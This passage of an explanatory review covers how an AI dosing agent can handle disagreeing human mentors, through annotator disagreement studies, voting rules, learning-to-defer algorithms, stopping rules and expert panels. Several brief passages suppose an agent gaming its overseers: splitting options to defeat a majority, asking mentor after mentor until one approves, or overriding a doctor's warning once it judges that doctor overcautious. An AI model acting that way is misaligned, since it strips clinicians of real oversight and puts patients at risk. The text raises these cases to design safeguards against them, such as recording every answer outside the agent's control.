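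Kohli points out that the comparison favours counting, because the standard was itself a count. If each conversation has a true label and the model finds it, the test still treats that label as an error whenever it differs from the count. The results therefore show that the model's labels differ from people's opinions, but they don't show that the opinions are correct. Kohli also tested only the simplest version of the model, and only on questions with two answers.

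### Telling values from mistakes

An agent can start by asking each mentor some of the same questions twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) breaks the error in a label down into the difficulty of the case, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing noise such as fatigue. Repeating a question to the same person isolates the noise. Suppose two mentors each contradict their own earlier answers in 10% of repeated cases. If they had the same settled views, they would also contradict each other in about 10% of cases. If they contradict each other in 30%, their settled views differ in about a quarter of cases (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.30). This assumes that slips are random and that the mentors don't remember their earlier answers.

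Chew and colleagues also extend their framework to tasks where each annotator has their own correct answer, and offer a test of which version suits a dataset better.

To separate settled false beliefs from values, which repetition can't do, the agent can share the facts and ask the two questions suggested earlier, about the likely risk and the highest acceptable risk. Suppose the cardiologist answers 4% and 2%, and the family doctor answers 1% and 5%. They differ on both, but the agent can look into the first. If further tests show that the risk is about 1%, both would approve the increase, and their different standards don't matter for this patient. If it is about 4%, they still disagree, and the disagreement is about values.

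The reasons people give can also help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators thought the post was at least offensive and disagreed only about whether it was hateful. In 58% of the cases where two annotators disagreed in this way, more than half of the words that either highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

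This suggests that the annotators noticed the same evidence but judged it by different standards. Some of the disagreement could still come from mistakes, since two people can highlight the same slang word and understand it differently. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, they can't distinguish different standards from noise.

Annotators can also review their own disagreements, as they did for *ToxiREX*. At first, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accounted for cases where different answers were both right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid interpretations.

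Patterns over time are another clue. In every batch of a collection of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, annotators disagreed most often about whether a text was negative or neutral. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes this to the indirect way people criticise in Setswana. In later batches, disagreement rose between all pairs of labels, which pointed to a problem with the work itself, such as people labelling without paying attention. Similarly, doctors who have always disagreed about frail patients may have different standards, but if they suddenly start to disagree about everything, they may just be tired.

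### Inferring a person's rules from their labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, look for such patterns automatically. They work from labels alone because explanations take annotators extra time, and because people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Their method builds an "annotator policy model" for each person:

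1. An AI model lists the safety-related concepts that occur in a set of texts, such as ammunition. For BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot exchanges labelled safe or unsafe, the final list had 483 concepts.
2. Another AI model helps mark which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average.
3. A simple statistical model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead this annotator to answer "unsafe". If none is present, it predicts "safe".

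All the policy models use the same list of concepts, so researchers can compare two annotators by looking for rules that only one of them follows.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five AI models acting as annotators. On BeaverTails, the policy models correctly predicted 71–83% of these annotators' labels for new texts. (The abstract gives the figure as more than 80%, which only some of the policy models reached.) In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the policy models recovered the difference. They also had texts edited to remove the concepts that had supposedly made them unsafe. The annotators' new labels usually matched the policy models' predictions, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

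Each pair of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the BeaverTails exchanges about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree more, because earlier studies found more disagreement among people than among AI models on such tasks. But BeaverTails comes without detailed labelling guidelines, so some of the conflict may be due to an unclear question rather than different values.

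The researchers then applied the method to the raters of the 350 DICES conversations and found several kinds of disagreement. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The Dawid-Skene model would correctly count this as a mistake. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the instructions didn't settle either point.

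Groups of raters also differed. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call a chatbot's reply unsafe when it responded kindly to a user who believed the Earth is flat and then changed the subject. A pattern this specific may fit only a handful of conversations, so it is weak evidence about a generation's values. Oesterling and colleagues also say that their models show which annotators disagree and on what, but not why.

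A clinic could use the same idea with age, kidney function and past bleeding as the concepts. If nearly all the cases where only the cardiologist objects involve patients over 70, the agent can ask her about age.

### Letting the majority decide

Most developers resolve disagreements by combining the mentors' answers into one with a voting rule. This lets the agent act immediately, but the rule favours some values over others, often without anyone having decided which ones it should favour.

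Such disagreements arise when companies train chatbots on human feedback. Annotators choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses exactly as the Borda count would. This 18th-century voting rule favours an option that is broadly acceptable over one that a narrow majority strongly prefers. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training the reward model, as many do, the scores instead rank responses by how many head-to-head contests each one wins.

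The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Here it is with doctors as the voters:

| Doctors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | raise the dose | keep the dose | switch drugs |
| 4 | raise the dose | switch drugs | keep the dose |
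| 9 | keep the dose | switch drugs | raise the dose |
| 4 | switch drugs | raise the dose | keep the dose |
| 2 | switch drugs | keep the dose | raise the dose |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Switching drugs wins with 25 points, ahead of keeping the dose (24) and raising it (20).
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is switching drugs. Raising the dose then beats keeping it by 12 to 11.
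- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Raising beats keeping by 12 to 11, keeping beats switching by 13 to 10, and switching beats raising by 15 to 8. These majorities form a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and keeping the dose wins.

The agent can also sway a vote by how it lists the options. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins. Similarly, an agent that listed "raise by 5%" and "raise by 10%" separately could defeat a majority that wants to raise the dose.

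Votes also don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that if each annotator makes only one comparison, the results look the same whether everyone is indifferent or half the group strongly disagrees with the other half. For some models of how people choose, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these situations apart.

### Keeping the full range of views

Plank, the perspectivists and Kohli want AI systems to learn how opinion is divided, not just the most common answer. This avoids hiding minority views, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do. If 60% of doctors would raise a patient's dose and 40% wouldn't, the agent still has to decide whether to raise it.

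Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether such training helps with disputed posts. They trained one model on majority labels, one on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and one with a separate component for each of 106 annotators. All three were right about 80% of the time on posts where the annotators had agreed. On disputed posts, the majority-label model was right 57.9% of the time, the proportion model 57.7%, and the model with separate components 54.5%. A prediction presumably counted as right if it matched the majority label, so the comparison is unfair to models meant to represent other views as well.

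The models did differ in confidence when they mislabelled posts on the border between hateful and offensive. The majority-trained model averaged 71%, compared with 50% for the one that modelled each annotator. Lower confidence on mistakes like these helps an agent decide when to escalate.

A clinic will rarely have enough mentors to measure how opinion is divided. Kohli's main experiments used sentence pairs with 100 ratings each. About ten ratings per pair were enough to estimate most splits well, but identifying the disputed pairs took 20 to 50 ratings. Three mentors can't show much, because they will split two to one 75% of the time if doctors in general are evenly divided, but also 27% of the time if 90% of doctors agree.

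Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, a method for choosing an action when opinions are divided. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery would be preferred to it on average. For the 23 doctors, it would have a 64% chance of keeping the dose, a 27% chance of raising it and a 9% chance of switching drugs. A chatbot that answers the same question for many people can use this method to represent several views. But it would be hard to justify giving two identical patients different drugs at random, unless the doctors considered the treatments equally good.

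### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers choose openly whose views a system should follow. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their answers and combines those answers into a verdict. It can also show how each juror would have voted, and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

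Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of 12 for judging toxic comments, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in the juries as in the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Two random annotators disagreed about these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

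Jury learning gives the agent an answer in every case and makes the choice of values visible, but it doesn't show that the choice is right. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist system, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors' answers are also only predictions of what real people would say, and a clinic with a few doctors has too little data to make good predictions.

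For the warfarin patient, the first decision would be whether the jury should consist of doctors at all. Doctors are better at estimating the risk of a bleed, but older patients who take blood thinners may be better judges of how much risk is worth accepting.

### Asking whoever has the authority to decide

The agent can also refer a disagreement about values to whoever has the authority to set the policy. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when annotators misunderstand the task, clearer rules when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. Harvey and colleagues list rewriting the instructions as the remedy for both ambiguity and subjectivity. When the problem is subjectivity, whoever rewrites the instructions decides whose values count, so that person should have the authority to do so.

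The agent may need an answer before the ethics committee can meet. A clinic can avoid much of this problem by setting the policy in advance. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the doctors' different standards affected the 100 cases with a risk between 2% and 5%. Setting one maximum acceptable risk would settle all of them. The agent would then ask its mentors only to estimate the risk, and could weight their estimates by skill.

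Skill is a poor reason to give someone more say over the limit itself. The cardiologist may be good at predicting bleeds, but that doesn't mean she knows how much a particular patient fears a stroke. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish voting on facts, where a larger and more diverse group tends to be more accurate, from combining preferences, where democratic rules normally give everyone an equal vote. They leave open whether that norm should apply to feedback for AI systems.

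If a group sets the limit, its members may exaggerate to get their way. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the median over the average for this reason. Suppose three people would accept risks of 2%, 5% and 5%. The average is 4%, and the first person can pull it down to 3.3% by claiming to accept no risk. The median stays at 5%. It would stay there even if the first person had a very good reason for being strict, though, so the group should hear the reasons before it votes.

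Sometimes no common limit is needed. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could have separate AI systems. This is easy with warfarin because one patient's dose doesn't affect anyone else. Each patient can set their own limit with a doctor before the agent starts work. Separate limits aren't possible when a single decision affects everyone, such as whether a public chatbot may discuss methods of suicide.

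Some cases will still fall outside any policy, and the agent will have to act on somebody's standard. It should record whose standard it used and which mentors objected, so that the person with authority can overrule the decision and set a policy for similar cases.

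## Which mentor should be asked, and how many?

An agent should ask the mentor whose answer is likely to be most useful in each case, and stop when another answer is no longer worth asking for. To do this, it has to learn which mentors are good at which cases, even though they may be busy, tired or off duty. Researchers have developed algorithms for many parts of this problem but have tested most of them on simulated mentors.

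### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between giving its own answer and passing on a particular expert's. An expert here can be a person or another AI system. The loss is 0 if the chosen answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and training aims to minimize the average loss.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, state the rule that achieves this. For a case x, let η(x) be the probability that the system's best answer is right, and let Accⱼ(x) be the probability that expert j is right. The system should find the expert with the highest Accⱼ(x) and defer to that expert if

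Accⱼ(x) ≥ η(x)

Otherwise, it should give its own best answer.

An agent deciding whether to ask for help, and whom to ask, should use each expert's accuracy on similar cases, not their overall accuracy. Suppose a patient taking warfarin has just started an antibiotic that interacts with it. The agent is 70% sure of its answer, and in such cases the cardiologist is right 80% of the time and the pharmacist 95%. The agent should ask the pharmacist, even if the cardiologist is more accurate overall.

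This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it is as misleading as plain accuracy when harm is rare. If 5% of cases are harmful, an agent that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time, so it would never consult a cardiologist who is right 90% of the time.

Comparing expected losses instead of accuracies solves this problem. With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrongly blocked increase and 100 for a harmful one, an agent that asks nobody has an expected loss of 5 if it raises the dose and 0.95 if it blocks the increase. If it follows the cardiologist's answer, its expected loss is 0.595. Asking her is therefore the best choice as long as taking up her time adds a loss of less than 0.355.

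### Why training uses a substitute loss

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each chosen to reduce its loss. The number of mistakes works poorly as the loss because a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Researchers therefore train the system on a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes smoothly.

The system gives a score to every possible answer and to every expert, and then takes the option with the highest score. For each training example, the standard surrogate is

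φ(right answer) + Σ φ(expert j), summed over the experts who were right

Here φ is a penalty that gets smaller as an option's score rises relative to the others. A common choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the option's share. Training therefore raises the scores of the right answer and of every expert who gave it.

This surrogate is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the system that minimises it also follows the best rule. Real systems have limited data, which makes having many experts a problem.

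### How more experts can make a system worse

Liu and colleagues found that adding experts hurt systems trained in the standard way, even though in principle an extra expert can never hurt, because the system can ignore them. They traced the problem to the surrogate loss.

Minimising the surrogate amounts to learning a set of target shares. For an answer with probability η of being right, the target share is

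η / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Each expert's target share is their accuracy divided by the same total. Suppose the system's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, its second-best answer has a 30% chance, and every expert is right 80% of the time:

| Target share | No experts | One expert | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Second-best answer | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
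| Each expert | – | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The options are still in the correct order, but the gap between the two answers has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.06. With limited data, the system can easily confuse options whose shares are so close. It then answers less accurately on its own, and that loss can outweigh the help from the new experts.

One remedy is to include only one expert in each training example, as Liu and colleagues' method PiCCE (short for "pick the confident and correct expert") does. For each training example, it discards the experts who got it wrong, then picks the one the system currently scores highest among the rest. Without the first step, the loss would jump whenever the top score passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, and training needs a smooth loss. PiCCE replaces the sum of accuracies in the formula with the probability that at least one expert is right, which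 can't exceed 1. The share of the best answer in the example therefore never falls below 0.30, however many experts there are.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on several sets of images. These are the error rates of the whole system, including the cases it deferred, when both methods used cross-entropy:

| Images | Experts | Number of experts | Standard surrogate | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
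| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | simulated | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| | | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | real people | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| | | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | two real pathologists, the rest simulated | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| | | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Each ImageNet expert specialised in five dog breeds, did fairly well on other breeds and guessed on everything else. With another common surrogate, the standard method's error on ImageNet rose from 45.8% with four experts to 66.6% with 20, while PiCCE's stayed at about 42%.

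The MiceBone result is the most relevant to human mentors because all eight experts were real annotators. But they had labelled the images in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a system asks them for help. PiCCE also didn't fully solve the problem, since its error on the colon images still rose as the number of simulated pathologists grew.

The proof that PiCCE finds the best expert assumes that adding the best expert to any group of the others raises the chance that somebody is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition can fail when experts share mistakes. Suppose that in one kind of case the cardiologist is right 80% of the time, and the pharmacist is right 60% of the time, but only when the cardiologist is also right. The family doctor is right 70% of the time, including every time the pharmacist is wrong. Adding the cardiologist to the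 pharmacist gives an 80% chance that somebody is right, but adding the family doctor gives 100%. The condition fails here, but PiCCE might still find the best expert because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

A clinic can also protect the agent's judgement by training the agent first, freezing it, and then training a separate "router" to choose between the agent and its mentors. Researchers call this two-stage deferral. The router still has to learn to distinguish between the mentors.

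### The cost of finding out who is good

Standard training needs every expert's answer to every example, so 1,000 cases and 20 doctors would take 20,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to at most one answer per example.

One algorithm keeps a list of routing rules that still fit the data reasonably well. For each example, it picks an expert at random, and the more the remaining rules differ over that expert, the more likely it is to request the expert's answer. An answer that had a 10% chance of being requested counts ten times, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

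On ten standard datasets, this method was about as accurate as full training but used less than 40% of the queries. The reduction grows with the number of experts. One dataset had 26 experts, so asking at most one per example cuts the queries to at most 4% of the full number.

The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one category and guessed on the others. Real doctors differ less sharply, so a router would probably need more answers to tell them apart. The method also requires the right answer to every training example, so a clinic would need gold cases, and it has few harmful ones.

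### Mentors who come and go

The family doctor may be off duty on Saturday, and the pharmacist may make more mistakes at the end of a long shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works, as the experts' availability and skill change. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right.

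Such a system sometimes chooses at random, because if it always chose the expert who had done best so far, it might never notice that another had improved. Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the system's total excess loss over the best fixed, simple (linear) scoring rule grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of cases. The average excess per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Cutting the bound on this average to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases, or 100 times as many under a more favourable condition.

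The random choices would be a serious problem in a clinic because they cover every available option, including the system's own possible answers. A dosing agent that followed the algorithm literally would sometimes raise a dose at random. Randomising only among mentors qualified to judge the case would be safer, but the theorem doesn't cover that version. The agent would also need to find out whether each decision was right, which it often can't.

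### Too much work for one mentor

Routers tend to send nearly everything to one expert. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes routers trained to divide exam questions in mathematics and history among three language models of different sizes. The largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of the questions, but a standard router sent it 99.6% of them.

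The paper's own method, MILD, requires stronger evidence before it chooses the dominant expert. It sent 83.3% of the questions to the largest model, which is close to the ideal share, but a router can match that share and still send the wrong questions to each expert. MILD's loss was only slightly lower than the standard router's (0.425 compared with 0.438), and the results varied by about 0.08 between runs.

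MILD's advantage was clearer when larger models also cost more to use. The standard router sent every question to the smallest model, although the largest was the best choice for 31.2% of them. MILD sent 17.9% of the questions to the largest model and reduced the loss from 0.928 to 0.813. All the experts in these experiments were AI models. With people, the same tendency to favor one expert could send every case to the cardiologist, including the few that the pharmacist would judge better, and soon create a long queue.

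Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include that queue in the decision. In their model, a language model answers a question with a certain confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to human experts. It should defer only if

cost of a mistake × probability that the model is wrong > marginal cost of asking

The marginal cost of asking an expert includes the expert's time and the extra waiting the question causes. Suppose a mistake costs 100 and the model is right 95% of the time, so accepting its answer has an expected cost of 5. The expert's time costs 1, each waiting question costs 1 an hour, and the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one question in any hour. If the queue is empty and no more questions are coming, asking adds an expected waiting cost of 2, for a total of 3, so the system should ask. If four questions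 are already waiting, the waiting cost rises to 10 and the total to 11, so the system should accept the model's answer.

At first, the system has no reliable estimate of how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it receives the right answer only for cases it defers. If a few lucky answers made its estimate too high, it would stop asking and never get the data to correct it. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore sets the estimate near the lowest value consistent with the data, so it asks more often while it has little evidence.

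The tests of the algorithm used mathematics and medical exam questions. The experts in the model are always right, unlike real mentors. The system can also only ask an expert or accept the answer without help, so it acts alone when the queue is full. An agent that adjusts drug doses needs a third option, such as leaving the dose unchanged until somebody is free, so that it doesn't act with the least supervision when the clinic is busiest.

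### Choosing a teacher

Deferral algorithms learn from cases with a right answer. An agent may also need to learn how much people value different outcomes, and some people are better at explaining this than others. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the problem as a "hidden utility bandit". At each step, the agent either acts, which produces an outcome of unknown value, or gives up some utility to ask a teacher which of two outcomes is better.

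Teachers differ in price and in how consistently they choose the better outcome. If the outcomes have values u₁ and u₂, a teacher with consistency β prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u₁ − u₂)))

The agent plans ahead, weighing what it could learn from each mentor against the drawbacks of asking and the benefit of acting now. In simulations of recommending papers and testing vaccines, this approach did better than simpler strategies.

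*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) found that less consistent teachers are often more informative, so the most consistent teacher is not always the best one to ask. A teacher with a β of 10 will almost always choose the better outcome, whether it is better by 1 or by 5, so the agent learns only which outcome is better. A teacher with a β of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so the agent can also learn the size of the difference from repeated answers. It needs to know that size to decide how much risk of a bleed is worth taking to prevent a stroke. This works only if the teacher's errors follow the formula, which may not be true of a tired doctor.

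Agents can also learn to prefer the wrong teacher. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) reports that agents in simulated navigation tasks chose the teacher with the lowest rewards about 93% of the time, although another offered rewards 20 times as high. The agents seemed to favour consistency over high rewards. A clinic that judged mentors by the harm that followed their advice might have a similar problem. A mentor who always said "leave the dose unchanged" would cause little visible harm, and the strokes that a higher dose would have prevented might never count against them.

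### Asking several mentors at once

The methods so far use one expert's answer. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) lets the system consult several. The system ranks all its options, including its own possible answers, by expected cost, which combines the chance of a mistake with the fee for asking. It then takes the k best and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

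Asking the same number of mentors, k, every time wastes questions on easy cases, so they also trained a second model to choose k for each case. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best fixed k got 94.7% of the images right by majority vote, with an average consultation budget of 0.199. Choosing k for each image got 95.53% right, which is about 16% fewer mistakes, with a budget of 0.192.

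The method works less well when mentors make the same mistakes, because it judges each option separately. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer, and two others are right 75% of the time and err independently. If the fees are equal, the three best individuals are the doctors who always agree, and their majority is right 80% of the time. One of them together with the two independent doctors would be right 86% of the time. A clinic should therefore compare whole panels instead of ranking doctors individually.

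An agent that wants to know what a whole panel would say may not have to ask everyone. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2024) treats the majority vote of all the experts as the right answer and estimates it from the few who have replied. An AI model's prediction helps set the starting probabilities.

Suppose a clinic has nine doctors and, before anyone replies, every possible number of "safe" answers from zero to nine is equally likely, with the rest being "harmful". If the first three doctors all say "safe", the chance that most of the nine would say so is 97.6%. If only two of the three do, the chance is 74%, and the agent might ask a fourth. The researchers tested their methods on two large collections of image labels from real people.

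Predicting a consensus makes sense for questions the panel has the authority to settle, such as how much risk the clinic should accept. It is less useful for questions of fact, because the agent will also predict any mistake that most of the doctors share.

### Correcting a mentor's answer

An inaccurate mentor can still be worth asking if the mistakes are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that predict a number and can adjust an expert's answer before using it. One example is a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high.

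Let h be the system's own prediction and M the expert's answer. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the expert and the system disagree. The system learns Δ from earlier answers and fixes it before it sees the new one. For example, the agent may estimate a 3% risk of a serious bleed while a doctor estimates 7%. If this doctor's estimates are usually two percentage points too high when they disagree by that much, the agent uses 5%.

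Correcting for a mentor's bias can also change whether the mentor is worth asking. Suppose the agent's own predictions have an average squared error of 3. The doctor's estimates are 2 too high on average, and their random errors have a variance of 1, so their average squared error is 5. If the agent had to use these estimates unchanged, it should never ask. If it can subtract 2 from each estimate, the average squared error falls to 1, so the doctor is worth asking for any fee below 2.

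The agent learns the correction from the answers it pays for. At first the correction is poor, so a useful expert may look worthless, and if the agent stopped asking, it would never find out. Montreuil and colleagues estimate how much of the error comes from the unfinished correction and favor experts who might still prove useful. On four test data streams, their method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

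Their system learns the true outcome after every prediction, but a clinic often doesn't. Letting the agent correct its supervisors also creates a safety problem, because it could treat a doctor's warning as permission to act after learning that this doctor worries too much. A clinic could let the agent correct risk estimates but require it to ask somebody else before overriding an explicit objection.

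### When to stop asking

An agent can decide after each answer whether to ask for another. Let q be the current probability that a dose increase is harmful, with the same costs as before. If the agent had to decide now, its expected loss would be

L(q) = min(100q, 1 − q)

The first term is the loss from raising the dose and the second is the loss from blocking the increase. If another mentor answers, the probability of harm will change to q₁ if the answer is "harmful" or to q₀ if it is "safe". The expected gain from asking is therefore

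L(q) − [P("harmful") · L(q₁) + P("safe") · L(q₀)]

The agent should ask if this gain is larger than the cost of asking, including the cost of any delay.

If the agent would take the same action after either answer, the gain from asking is zero. The two new probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to q. For a fixed action, the expected loss is linear in the probability, so it also averages to its value before asking. Another answer might make the agent more confident, but that has no value unless the answer could change the action.

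The three warfarin mentors show how this works. They have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 and err independently, and the base rate is 5%:

| Answers so far | Probability of harm | Best action now | Next mentor | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | block | cardiologist | 0.355 |
| Cardiologist "harmful" | 32.1% | block | pharmacist | 0 |
| Cardiologist "safe" | 0.58% | raise | pharmacist | 0.109 |
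| Cardiologist "safe", pharmacist "safe" | 0.25% | raise | family doctor | 0 |
| Cardiologist "safe", pharmacist "harmful" | 1.35% | block | family doctor | 0.287 |

If the cardiologist objects, the agent should block the dose increase at once, because the other two could not change the decision even if both said "safe". If she approves, the agent should ask the pharmacist next. If the pharmacist also approves, the agent should raise the dose. Otherwise, the family doctor's answer decides.

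The agent makes the same decisions as it would if it always asked all three mentors and weighted their answers correctly, but over 1,000 cases it needs only about 2,120 answers instead of 3,000.

The agent sometimes has to look more than one answer ahead. Suppose it loses 0.13 for each answer it requests. The pharmacist's answer alone has an expected gain of 0.109, which is not enough to justify asking. But the agent can ask the family doctor if the pharmacist objects, which raises the value of asking the pharmacist to 0.156. Similarly, one more answer can't overturn the cardiologist's objection, but five colleagues, each with an accuracy of 0.7, could if they all said "safe". That rarely happens, so asking them would be worthwhile only if the agent lost almost nothing for each answer.

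The agent must keep every answer it gets. If it could ignore objections and ask until somebody approved, it would get permission for almost anything. If five independent colleagues are each right 70% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will call a harmful proposal safe. A clinic can prevent this by recording all the answers outside the agent's control and calculating the probability from the full record.

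### Whom to ask for a second opinion

A second opinion from somebody who is certain to agree is worthless, so it seems sensible to ask a mentor who is likely to disagree. This idea is only partly right. Suppose the cardiologist has said that the increase is safe, and the agent can ask one more person:

| Second mentor | Chance of disagreeing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A cardiologist, 90% accurate, who errs independently | 10.5% | 0.42 |
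| The pharmacist, 70% accurate, who errs independently | 30.2% | 0.11 |
| A cardiologist, 90% accurate, who repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| Somebody who tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |

The agent needs a second mentor who is likely to disagree when the first is wrong and agree when the first is right. The mentor who answers by tossing a coin is the most likely to disagree but the least useful. The pharmacist is slightly more useful than the second cardiologist, who would miss most of the same dangers as the first.

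To find such a mentor, the agent has to predict what each of the others would say, given what the first mentor said. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Benz and Rodriguez, 2022) presents a model for this. The model groups similar experts and assumes that the same chance influences affect everyone in a group. If one expert gives an unexpected answer, the model assigns a higher probability to the others in the group doing the same. On synthetic and real data, it predicted second opinions more accurately than a model that ignored this connection.

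To judge which mentor would be right when it predicts a disagreement, the agent still needs a record of how often each mentor catches the other's mistakes on difficult gold cases.

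## Do panels of experts do better than the best single expert?

A panel of experts usually does better than its average member, but it doesn't always beat its best one. The groups of radiologists that Wolf and colleagues studied outperformed their best members, but a majority vote of the three warfarin mentors would be right less often than the cardiologist alone. Most studies of panels make only the easier comparison, with the average member. That comparison is still useful because an agent can't follow the best mentor until it knows who that is.

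### Doctors who diagnose the same cases

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 practice cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors and medical students. Users work alone and list possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely. For each case, the researchers drew ten users' lists at random. They scored one list on its own and combined the others into groups of two to nine. A diagnosis got one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. A person or group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three.

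| People | Cases right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

More than half of the gain came from the second person. This differs from the simplest yes-or-no questions, where a second mentor who is no better than the first never raises accuracy. When doctors list possible diseases, the second doctor may name one that the first didn't think of.

Lists also give groups an unfair advantage, because a person who names one disease has only one chance to be right, while a group nearly always fills all three places. But groups of nine still did 19.7 percentage points better than individuals when Barnett and colleagues counted only the first choice of each person and each group.

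Groups of non-specialists even beat specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 such cases, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, pairs of non-specialists 77.7% and groups of nine non-specialists 85.5%. But individual non-specialists were right 63.9% of the time, so the specialists were only slightly better than them. The result therefore doesn't show that a group can replace someone as far ahead of the others as the cardiologist is in the warfarin example.

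Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, point out a flaw in this study. Barnett and colleagues merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for wrong ones, so votes for the same wrong answer were split when doctors worded it differently, while votes for the right answer always added up. Kurvers and colleagues wrote software that merges all synonyms using a standard medical vocabulary. They applied it to 1,333 of the same cases, so their study is a check on the method rather than independent evidence. Accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten.

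Some of that gain may come from wording rather than medical knowledge. The software required an exact match and discarded the 13% of diagnoses it couldn't identify. A lone doctor who used an unusual term for the right disease was therefore counted as wrong, but in a group of ten, someone else had probably used the standard term.

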